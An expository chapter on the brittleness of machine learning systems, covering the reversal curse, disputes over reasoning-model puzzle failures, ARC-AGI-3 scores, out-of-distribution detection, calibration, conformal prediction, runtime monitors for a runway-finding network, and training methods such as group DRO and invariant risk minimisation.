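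After training on sentences that put the description before the name, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name for a description 96.7 per cent of the time, but the right description for a name only 0.1 per cent of the time. When the training sentences put the name first, it gave the right description 50.0 per cent of the time and never gave the right name. It assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the data. Changing the model size or training settings, adding more data, and including other facts in both orders did not help.

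Berglund and colleagues also looked for this effect in facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time. Given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. This result is less certain, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appears in GPT-4's training data.

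Models can infer the link between two names in either direction when the fact is in the prompt, so the fault lies in how training stores facts. A conceptual representation should be reusable in new situations, but a link that works in only one direction cannot be reused even in this very simple case.

Later work traced the reversal curse to the training method. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that it persists even with trillions of words of training text, because most things are mentioned rarely. Training on each text both forwards and backwards, with names left intact, made models far better at reversing facts. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared GLM and Llama, which have different training objectives. On one test, GLM scored about 80 per cent and Llama zero, and changing Llama's training method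 then raised its score by about 70 points. The reversal curse is therefore weak evidence that neural networks in general cannot learn relations.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

By 2025, developers were training reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested several of these models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of $n$ disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

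On small puzzles, ordinary language models matched or beat reasoning models. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and the accuracy of both kinds dropped to zero on large ones. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write less working, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi did not help.

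Performance also differed between puzzles in ways that difficulty does not explain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 100 correct moves in the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi. In River Crossing it made only about four, and failed the three-pair version, which can be solved in 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. If so, the difference is another effect of familiarity, like the one in base nine.

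Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the collapse came mostly from the design of the experiment. With a boat for three, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the study marked models wrong for not solving these versions. In Tower of Hanoi, each move takes about ten tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes, so the 8,191 moves for 13 disks need about 82,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. Some models stopped early and wrote that the list was getting too long. When Lawsen instead requested a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models nearly always got it right, although he ran too few trials for a firm result.

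Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They pointed out that the models were already failing at seven or eight disks, well within the limit, and at three pairs in River Crossing. With ten disks, the models usually made their first wrong move within the first 100 of about 1,000 moves. The method had not helped with a less well-known puzzle either.

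A replication supported part of each side's case. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on river crossings, using only solvable puzzles. The model reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. In the Tower of Hanoi, it still began to fail at around eight disks, even when it had to supply only a few moves at a time. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that the output limit only partly explains the failures.

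The word "collapse" may also overstate what happened. If a model gets each move right 99 per cent of the time, whatever the size of the puzzle, its chance of finishing without a mistake is $0.99^{\,2^n-1}$.

| Disks | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | 31 | 63 | 127 | 255 | 511 |
| Chance of no mistake | 73% | 53% | 28% | 8% | 0.6% |

These invented numbers produce a steep fall with no change in ability. A constant error rate can't explain everything in the study, though, because it would put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first error at about the same move with 12 disks as with ten, and the model made its first error sooner with 12. Shojaee and colleagues also found that the collapse remained when they removed the random element from one model's choice of words, but a model can make mistakes without randomness.

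The only part of the original claim that still holds is that these models could not reliably carry out a long procedure by hand, even one they could write as a program. This is a problem for anyone who needs the moves, but it is easily fixed by letting the model run the program. The failure does not show that the models had no grasp of the puzzle.

### Definitions without application

Exams for people rely on a similar link, because someone who can define a concept can usually apply it. An examiner can therefore judge understanding from a few well-chosen questions. Mancoridis and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, call these keystone questions and report that language models can answer them correctly without understanding the concept. They call this failure potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend. As a hypothetical example, a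 model might correctly explain that the first line of a haiku has five syllables and then write a first line with six.

If the failure is as pervasive as reported, a model's score on an exam for people is hard to interpret. The same score from a person would be evidence of abilities the exam does not test directly, but in a model those abilities may not accompany the ones it tests. The Spanish passages in the study by Gurnee and colleagues show how this could happen, since the encoding Claude used to name the language did not control the language it wrote in.

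However, a model that misapplies a definition may still have the concept. Language models work with tokens rather than sounds, so counting syllables is awkward for them. As with the Tower of Hanoi, a model could have the right rule and carry it out badly. A tester could check this by giving the model the syllable counts and asking it to judge other people's haiku. If it still made mistakes, the problem would probably be with the concept rather than the counting.

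### Unfamiliar games

The strongest evidence that newer models can handle novel problems comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games made by the ARC Prize Foundation. The games come without instructions, so a player must experiment to learn what the actions do and what the goal is, and then reach it. People can solve all of the games.

By the foundation's figures, the best model scored 0.50 per cent when the benchmark came out in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the same standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. In the standard one, the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The foundation also ran Astra on a second harness that uses OpenAI's own context management, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one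 turn to the next and compresses long histories. The table shows the percentage scores at four levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two figures came from different harnesses. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that keeping the reasoning and compressing the history tripled Sol's score. The fair comparison over time is between 0.50 and 62.7 per cent, which is still a large gain for six months.

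A company that uses Astra could also use OpenAI's context management, so the higher figure, 99.9 per cent, is a better guide to what the whole product can do on such games. The gap also means that a low score on the standard harness may partly reflect lost working rather than an inability to learn the rules.

Astra's notes suggest that it solved the games by recording objects, coordinates and rules in a compact code of its own and using them to plan several moves ahead. ARC Prize calls these notes symbolic world models. They track how the state of a game changes, but they are written text and give little evidence of how the network encodes the game internally. In a separate run where Astra could write programs, it built a maze solver for one game, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what it saw.

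The foundation also compared Astra with about 500 members of the public. On 96 per cent of levels, Astra with OpenAI's context management and maximum effort needed fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. It was therefore not solving the games by trying everything. The foundation had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure.

### What the games leave open

These results show that language models can do more than match new problems to familiar ones, at least in the ordinary sense of "familiar". The 2024 conclusion by Mirzadeh and colleagues that language models were incapable of genuine logical reasoning is also out of date, because a model that works out the rules of an unfamiliar game and then plans with them is doing much of what they said was missing.

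It is less clear how new the games were. Some are public, so developers could train on games of the same kind even if they never saw the ones used for scoring. A scored game could then be new even though the training distribution covered its format well. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize itself says they don't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

Nor does a high score show that a model gives the same answer when an irrelevant detail changes. Let $a$ be the share of problems that a model gets right in their original form, $b$ the share it gets right after a harmless alteration, and $f$ the share on which it is right in one form and wrong in the other. If $a + b$ is at least 1, then

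$$|a-b| \;\le\; f \;\le\; 2-a-b$$

GPT-4o scored 95.0 per cent on the original school problems and 94.9 per cent with new names and numbers. With those averages, its result could have changed on anywhere from 0.1 to 10.1 per cent of the problems. To find the actual figure, a tester has to match each problem with its altered version and report $f$ itself. Testers could do the same for ARC-AGI-3 by changing the colours or layout of each game and counting how often a model fails the altered version of a game it had solved.

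Games also give a model more chance to recover from a mistake than the altered problems do. If Astra is wrong about what an action does, the next screen shows the actual result, and the model can correct its notes before going on. A model answering the kiwi problem gets no such feedback. Nor does a model reading patient notes with one irrelevant detail, if the doctor acts on its first answer.

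## Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

A doctor who has to act on a system's first answer needs some sign of when to distrust it. Most classifiers give a confidence figure with each answer, but it is an unreliable warning because it often stays high when the input is unlike the training data. This is partly because of how classifiers calculate confidence.

The last layer of a classifier gives each category $k$ a score $f_k(x)$, which can be any number. The softmax function turns the $K$ scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

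$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The confidence figure is the largest of these probabilities. Suppose a program that knows only cats and dogs gives a photograph of a cat a score of 12 for "cat" and 9 for "dog". Its confidence is 95 per cent. If it gives a photograph of an aeroplane 4 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", its confidence is also 95 per cent, because the figure depends only on the difference between the scores, which is 3 in both cases.

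Softmax estimates $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each answer given the input, assuming that one of the listed answers is right. Bosco (2026), in *Uncertainty and Out of Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, calls this the closed-set setting. The formula leaves out $p(x)$, the probability of the input itself, so it doesn't measure whether training contained anything like that input.

### Far from the training data

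Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for a common class of networks, confidence rises towards 100 per cent as inputs move far enough from the data. These networks are built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero.

Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input. Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. The input moves along a straight line, which can enter each region only once, so it eventually reaches a region that it never leaves. From then on the scores are

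$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed. Unless two categories tie for the largest $v_k \cdot x$, the highest score pulls away from the rest in proportion to $\alpha$. If there are two categories and the gap is $0.5\alpha$, confidence is 62 per cent at $\alpha = 1$, 88 per cent at $\alpha = 4$ and 99.995 per cent at $\alpha = 20$. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides every score by the same number, only delays the rise.

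Some classifiers do become less confident on unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues also proved that networks which score an input by its distance from stored training examples have almost equal confidence in every category when the input is far from all of those examples.

The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, and pixel values can't. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) repeats this caveat. To test images within the valid pixel range, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise until four networks were 99.9 per cent confident about them, then forced the pixels back into that range. Each network was still more than 95 per cent confident about over 98 per cent of the resulting images. The proof does not cover transformers, the networks behind current language models, because their attention layers are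 not piecewise linear.

### Calibration under shift

A system is justified in reporting 95 per cent confidence if it is right in 95 per cent of such cases. This agreement between stated confidence and accuracy is called calibration. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety: Reliable Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning* gives the example of a calibrated system that rates a set of retinal scans as 80 per cent likely to show disease, and eight in ten of them do. Engineers can check calibration on held-out data, but this check has the same weakness as measuring accuracy that way. The overconfident system at the screening clinic could have been perfectly calibrated on its training population.

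*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) measured how calibration changes under shift for a range of methods. The tests used images, text and ad-click records, with some of the images corrupted by increasing amounts. Calibration got worse as the shift grew, whatever the method, and a method's calibration on familiar data was a poor predictor of its calibration on shifted data. Temperature scaling worked well on familiar data but fell behind other methods on shifted data.

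Ensembles, which average the probabilities of several networks with different random starting values, held up best. D'Amour and colleagues found with pixelated pictures that such networks can agree on ordinary inputs and differ on altered ones. If two networks are each 95 per cent confident of opposite answers, the ensemble gives each answer 50 per cent, which is a usable warning. But if all the networks have learned the same shortcut, they will agree, and the ensemble will be as confident as any of them.

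Language models can also state their confidence in words. In *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Phan, Gatti and colleagues had models do this on very hard questions written by experts. The models got most answers wrong while stating high confidence, with calibration errors above 70 per cent. But the exam included only questions that leading models of the time had failed, so the result exaggerates how overconfident the models would be on ordinary questions. In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) cite an earlier finding that larger models that followed instructions better had become less reliable and gave wrong answers confidently.

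Scoring rules may partly explain why language models guess when they are unsure. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong one or "I don't know". A model that is only 10 per cent sure of an answer therefore scores better on average by guessing. If the test deducted $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the model's expected score only when its chance of being right exceeded $t$. With $t = 0.9$, the penalty would be nine points.

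### Three ways to detect an unfamiliar input

Engineers can add a detector that rejects out-of-distribution inputs instead of relying on the confidence figure directly. Many detectors reduce each input to one number and compare it with a threshold, often set to let through 95 per cent of held-out familiar inputs. This fixes the false alarm rate at 5 per cent, or one false alarm every two seconds for a camera that takes ten pictures a second, but it doesn't fix how many unfamiliar inputs get through.

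The simplest detector uses the classifier's highest softmax score as its measure of confidence and rejects the input if that score is below a threshold. Hein and colleagues measured the percentage of unfamiliar pictures that passed this test.

| Network trained on | Unfamiliar pictures | Average confidence on them | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 65.4 | 12.1 |
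| Handwritten digits | Handwritten letters | 82.1 | 37.4 |
| House numbers | Objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | 73.2 | 34.8 |
| Objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | House numbers | 80.0 | 78.3 |
| 100 kinds of object (CIFAR-100) | House numbers | 57.0 | 86.5 |

The last network was the least confident about unfamiliar pictures but accepted more of them than any other network. It was also less confident about familiar pictures, so the confidence threshold had to be low to accept those.

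Hein and colleagues then altered each noise image to make the network as confident as possible, and penalised that confidence during training. For the CIFAR-10 network, this cut the share of house numbers that passed from 78.3 to 11.8 per cent. It barely helped with pictures from CIFAR-100, which look much more like the network's own training data. The share of those that passed fell only from 71.5 to 71.1 per cent.

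The energy score keeps the information that softmax discards. It takes in the same scores and combines them as

$$E(x) = -\ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}$$

The detector rejects inputs whose energy is above a threshold. The energy is about $-12.05$ for the cat and $-4.05$ for the aeroplane, so a threshold of $-8$ accepts the cat and rejects the aeroplane, even though both pictures had the same softmax confidence. However, ordinary training gives no reason to expect unfamiliar inputs to have higher energy. The training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so adding a constant to all the scores for an input changes the energy but not the loss. The detector can also fail far from the training data. If the highest score keeps growing along Hein's straight line, the energy keeps falling and the detector rates the input as more and more familiar.

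Further training can widen the gap between the energies of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) compared six detection methods on photographs of plant disease and found that this kind of training worked best, without reducing accuracy on familiar pictures. The result covers only one dataset, but it is harder than the small, uniform collections researchers usually use to test detectors.

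The third detector measures distance in feature space. Its input is $h(x)$, the list of numbers in one of the network's later layers. Before use, engineers calculate the average list $\mu_c$ for each training category and a matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how the lists normally vary around those averages. The detector then finds the nearest category:

$$d(x) = \min_c\; (h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu_c)$$

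The system rejects the input if the distance $d(x)$ is above the threshold. Because the distance is divided by the normal variation, an unusual value counts for more in a feature that normally varies little. Another version measures the distance to the nearest stored examples, so the engineer must choose how to measure it. DataEval's *Identify out-of-distribution samples*, a software guide, compares straight-line distance with the angle between lists of numbers.

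Measuring an input's distance from the training data fails to detect unfamiliar inputs when the network has not encoded the difference that matters. A classifier that tells bears from dogs by the snow in the picture may place a snowmobile among the bears. *Position*, a paper on Capital One's research site, makes this objection to all detectors that rely on a classifier's features or uncertainty. A network trained to separate cats from dogs does not need to represent the features that distinguish an aeroplane from both.

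### What no detector can learn

Better algorithms cannot entirely solve the problem of detecting unfamiliar inputs. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang and colleagues (2022) proved that no algorithm trained only on familiar data can come close to the best possible detector for every kind of unfamiliar data if familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap. For example, the same blurred picture could show a known vehicle or a new one. The best decision depends on how often each occurs, but the training data contain no information about the new one. Even without overlap, learning can fail if the algorithm must choose from a limited family of detection rules and the number of possible inputs is infinite. The paper also identifies narrower conditions under which learning succeeds, such as when the number of possible inputs is finite, there is no overlap and the family of rules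 is rich enough. A detector's test results therefore hold for the kinds of unfamiliar input in the test, and extending them to other kinds requires an assumption.

Average results also hide how risk builds up with use. Vasiliuk (2025), in *On Risk Assessment for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argues that a single rare event can matter more than the average, and that the risk depends on both the rate of unfamiliar inputs and the number of inputs processed. If one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar and the detector misses one in 20 of those, it misses one in 20,000 inputs overall. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour, and the chance of at least one miss in that hour is about 83 per cent. (This treats the pictures as independent. Misses in real video come in runs, so there would be fewer separate incidents, each lasting longer.)

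### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction takes another approach and gives a set of answers with a guaranteed chance of containing the right one. The usual version has four steps:

1. Set aside $n$ labelled examples that played no part in training.
2. Give each a strangeness score, for instance 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the right answer.
3. Choose a tolerated error rate $\varepsilon$, and let $q$ be the score in position $(n+1)(1-\varepsilon)$, rounded up, when the scores run from lowest to highest.
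4. For a new input, return every answer whose strangeness is at most $q$.

With 99 calibration examples and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $q$ is the 90th lowest score. If the new example is exchangeable with the others, meaning that every order of the 100 examples is equally likely, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It is among the lowest 90 with 90 per cent probability, so the set contains the right answer at least that often. The argument works for any classifier, although a bad one will produce large, unhelpful sets.

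The guarantee holds on average over the population that supplied the calibration data. In an invented example, 5 per cent of patients have a rare form of a disease, and their prediction sets never contain the right answer. The sets for everyone else contain it 94.7 per cent of the time, which gives 90 per cent overall. At a specialist clinic where half the patients have the rare form, the same sets would contain the right answer only 47 per cent of the time. The clinic's patients are not exchangeable with those in the calibration data, but the sets do not necessarily get larger as a result, and an unfamiliar input can produce a single confident, wrong answer.

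Shakhovska and colleagues generalise the point. They construct two models that differ only in the weight on one input, such as a sensor channel that is silent in normal operation. That input is always zero in the certification data, so the two models have the same accuracy, calibration and conformal coverage there. When the channel becomes active in use, one of the models fails. The result is true almost by construction, but it shows that no number of measurements of a model's predictions on the certification data can certify it for conditions missing from that data. Shakhovska and colleagues propose also examining the model's internal structure. They acknowledge that their theorem does not apply to detectors that work during use, and a detector that checked for activity on a normally silent channel would catch this fault.

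### Three monitors on a landing aircraft

A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks a system while it runs and can reject its input or its answer. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) reviewed detection methods for autonomous systems and report growing interest in them among safety engineers. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tried three monitors on a small network that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft.

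The first monitor checked whether each picture was taken within the operational design domain, the written set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. It used the aircraft's position and angles, which other sensors would supply in flight, and rejected a picture if, for example, the aircraft was more than three nautical miles from the runway or rolled by more than 10 degrees. The second monitor checked for unfamiliar pictures by measuring brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and the amount of edge detail. It rejected a picture if any value was at the extremes of the training data, for instance in the outer 1 per cent.

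The third monitor looked for signs of a network error, since a network can be right about an unfamiliar picture and wrong about a familiar one. During development, the team recorded the numbers in the network's last layer whenever it found a runway correctly, sorted them into groups and drew a box around each group. In use, the monitor rejected any detection whose numbers fell outside every box.

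The team trained the network on 6,410 synthetic pictures of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 pictures of 79 other runways. The first three columns of figures are percentages of all test pictures. The last column is calculated from the other three and shows the error rate among the pictures that the monitors let through.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Error rate after monitoring |
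|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| Operating conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| Picture statistics | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
| Network activity | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement one another and together caught about half the errors, but conclude that they reject too many correct results for safety-critical use. The last column is even more discouraging, because the monitors together did little better than random rejection. They rejected 41 per cent of the pictures and caught errors on 9.7 per cent of all pictures, while rejecting as many at random would have caught errors on 8.2 per cent. Only the network-activity monitor was clearly better than chance on its own, since 38 per cent of the results it rejected were wrong, against 20 per cent of all results.

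The picture-statistics monitor was meant for damaged pictures, and it did better on them. Under the weakest random noise, the network was wrong on 31.9 per cent of pictures. The monitor caught all of these errors, but it rejected 99.8 per cent of all pictures. Dario and colleagues consider this rejection rate acceptable because such damage is rare. But under medium frosted-glass blur, the network was wrong on 38.6 per cent of pictures and the monitor caught only 6.0 percentage points of these errors, presumably because the blur left the four statistics within their usual range.

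The network-activity monitor had the opposite weakness. Under the strongest noise, 81.6 per cent of pictures produced errors, and the monitor caught only 4.7 of those 81.6 percentage points. It depends on numbers from the network that the noise has disrupted, so it can fail at the same time as the system it is supposed to check.

### Where an alarm helps

Eric Heim and Cole Frank discuss defence uses in *Out of Distribution Detection*, written for Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. In one of their scenarios, a surveillance system that learned to identify vehicles in the desert mistakes civilian vehicles for military targets in snowy mountains. A US Air Force targeting program has also been confidently wrong. Heim and Frank add that detectors of unfamiliar inputs often have to run on small computers in the field, that labelled military data are scarce, and that an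 enemy may design inputs to fool both the system and its detector.

They expect that no method will catch every unreliable answer, because each relies on hard-to-verify assumptions about what is normal. They therefore call detection a "last line of defense", to be used alongside thorough testing, monitors for known faults and an analysis of the conditions the system can handle.

Even perfect detection of unfamiliar inputs is directly valuable only where a system can fall back into a safe mode, as Lohn argued in 2020. Driver assistance can hand control to the driver, as long as the driver is awake and attentive. A vehicle can sometimes switch from a camera to radar, but it then depends on fewer sensors, and the fallback is reliable only to the extent that the sensors are independent of each other. Lohn contrasts these cases with a car that has no steering wheel and a sleeping passenger, which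 must swerve or stay in its lane however unfamiliar the scene. A military system cut off from communications has the same problem, as does a cyber defence that must act faster than a person can.

A fallback can also disappear within seconds. The landing pictures cover distances from 3 nautical miles down to 0.08. At 140 knots, a typical approach speed for an airliner, an aircraft 3 nautical miles away reaches the runway in 77 seconds, so the crew has time to take over or abandon the landing. At 0.08 nautical miles, the crew has only two seconds. Lohn argues that for cases like this, testers have to estimate how often unfamiliar inputs will occur and how well the system performs on them, because the system will have to act on them.

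## Ways to make systems less brittle, and what opponents still find

Lohn's driverless car with a sleeping passenger has to act even when it detects that a scene is unfamiliar, so its makers need it to be right about more of these scenes. Engineers have tried broader training data, different training objectives and adjustments after training. Several of these help when conditions change by accident, but they work less well against an opponent who searches for a failure.

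### Broader training data

CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021, held up better under natural shifts than earlier models. It learned from 400 million web pictures and their accompanying text. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a caption. Training moves the lists for matching pairs closer together and the lists for mismatched pairs further apart. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest.

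On the new ImageNet pictures from Recht and colleagues, most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points and CLIP loses about 6. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, looked for the cause. More accurate models usually do better under shift anyway, so they first fitted a curve $\beta$ that predicts an ImageNet model's accuracy on new pictures from its accuracy on ordinary ones. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats that prediction:

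$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big)$$

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once. To test the effect of captions, researchers recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures, then trained some networks on the pictures with that text and others on the same pictures with ordinary category labels. The two groups had about the same effective robustness, far below CLIP's.

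They then did the reverse with about 15 million captioned Flickr pictures, on which CLIP-style training does produce robust models. They trained a network on the pictures alone, using the captions only to search for category names. It scored 35.7 per cent on ImageNet and 18.8 per cent on average under shift, compared with 37.9 and 19.9 per cent for CLIP-style training on the same pictures.

The other possible explanations for the robustness also failed. Matching pairs during training gave little robustness when the pictures came only from ImageNet. Some phrasings of the text prompts seemed to help, but no more than mixing in random guesses, which stay at chance accuracy under shift. Miller and colleagues had already ruled out the size of the training set. That left the choice of pictures, and Fang and colleagues concluded that a more diverse training distribution was the main cause of the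 robustness.

The evidence for this is good, but the Flickr models were right less than 40 per cent of the time on ordinary pictures, and stronger models might behave differently. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called the cause an open question. Broader data may work mainly by making fewer inputs unfamiliar, since training pictures taken from the web probably include sketches. That is little help with a new hospital scanner whose images are not on the web. Fang and colleagues also cite a finding that effective robustness declines almost steadily during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general model to a particular job. A company could therefore buy a robust model and lose much of that robustness while adapting it.

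### Variety from a simulator

When robotics engineers cannot collect varied enough training data, they can generate it. In domain randomisation, they train a system in a simulator and randomly change properties such as lighting, colours, friction and weight. If the simulated worlds vary enough, the real world may look to the system like another variation. Random colours and textures also make texture useless as a shortcut, as the repainted ImageNet pictures did.

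*Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) trained an object detector only on simulated pictures with unrealistic textures. The detector located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) widened the range of variation automatically as the controller improved. The real hand solved the cube about 60 per cent of the time, but only 20 per cent from the hardest scrambles.

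The method's main limit is that engineers have to decide what to vary. For example, a robot trained in a simulator with many kinds of dry floor but no wet ones gets no practice on wet floors.

### Changing the training objective

Ordinary training minimises average loss, which a group as small as the waterbirds on land in the earlier bird pictures barely affects. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

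$$\min_\theta\; \max_{g}\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$, and each combination of bird and background is a group. During training, the method gives more weight to the group with the highest loss.

Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO needs something to stop the network from memorising its training pictures. A network that fits every training picture has almost no loss in any group, so there is nothing left for the objective to correct. With a strong penalty on weights, group DRO scored 84.6 per cent on the worst combination, compared with 21.3 per cent for ordinary training under the same penalty. However, group DRO requires someone to identify the groups and label the training examples accordingly, which is impossible for a shortcut that nobody has noticed.

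Another method needs less computation because it keeps the trained network and retrains only the last layer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, did this with a small set of examples in which the shortcut no longer predicted the answer. The method matched or beat more elaborate ones on standard tests. The networks had therefore encoded the bird as well as the background, and only the last layer's weighting of them was wrong. This shows that a network can rely on a shortcut even when it has learned the relevant features. But retraining the last layer cannot recover a feature that the earlier layers never computed, which may have been the problem in the networks that Shah and colleagues trained on banded data.

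Invariant risk minimisation tries to find core features without group labels. It needs data from several environments, such as different hospitals. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), who introduced it in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, looked for an internal encoding $\Phi$ for which a single final classifier $w$ is the best choice in every environment $e$:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\; \sum_e R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w \in \arg\min_{w'} R_e(w' \circ \Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

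$R_e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. In the earlier task, the core feature is right 90 per cent of the time. Suppose the shortcut is right 95 per cent of the time at one hospital and 80 per cent at another. The best weight for the core feature is 2.20 at both hospitals, but the shortcut's best weight is 2.94 at the first and 1.39 at the second. No single classifier that uses both features can be best at both hospitals, so the method has to drop the shortcut.

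But if the shortcut is equally reliable at both hospitals, the condition gives no reason to drop it. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) showed that, even in a simple linear setting, the method can fail unless there are more environments than shortcut features. Few hospital groups could supply that many environments.

### Plain training as the benchmark

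By 2020 researchers had proposed many such methods, each of which seemed to beat ordinary training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared them in a common test suite called DomainBed. One of its datasets, PACS, contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. A model trains on three of these and is tested on the fourth. When all the methods were tuned with equal care, ordinary training matched the specialised ones.

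Tuning matters because every method has settings that someone must choose. A researcher who chooses them by looking at results on the new domain uses information that no engineer would have before deployment. Researchers are still studying this problem. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) used 540 training runs to compare ways of deciding which saved version of a model to keep.

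More recent results show modest gains at best. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), ordinary training averages 83.8 per cent on PACS, invariant risk minimisation 81.1 per cent and the newer method SAGM 86.4 per cent. But *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) lists ordinary training at 85.5 per cent on the same dataset. SAGM beats the two ordinary-training figures by 2.6 and 0.9 points respectively, so much of its advantage could come from how carefully researchers ran the baseline. On VLCS, another dataset, the 2025 paper lists 77.5 per cent for ordinary training, 76.7 for group DRO and 78.5 for invariant risk minimisation.

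These results are consistent with the large gain from group DRO on the bird pictures, where the researchers knew the shortcut and had labelled the groups. With PACS, a method has to handle sketches without training on any, and knowing the source of each training picture may not help much in predicting how sketches will differ.

### Adjusting a system in use

Some corrections need no retraining. If only the share of each answer has changed, from $p(y)$ to $q(y)$, a clinic can correct the system's probabilities directly:

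$$q(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p(y \mid x)\,\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

At the screening clinic described earlier, the formula corrects the system's 89 per cent to 30 per cent. It works only if the disease looks the same on a scan as it did in the training data and the clinic knows how common it is.

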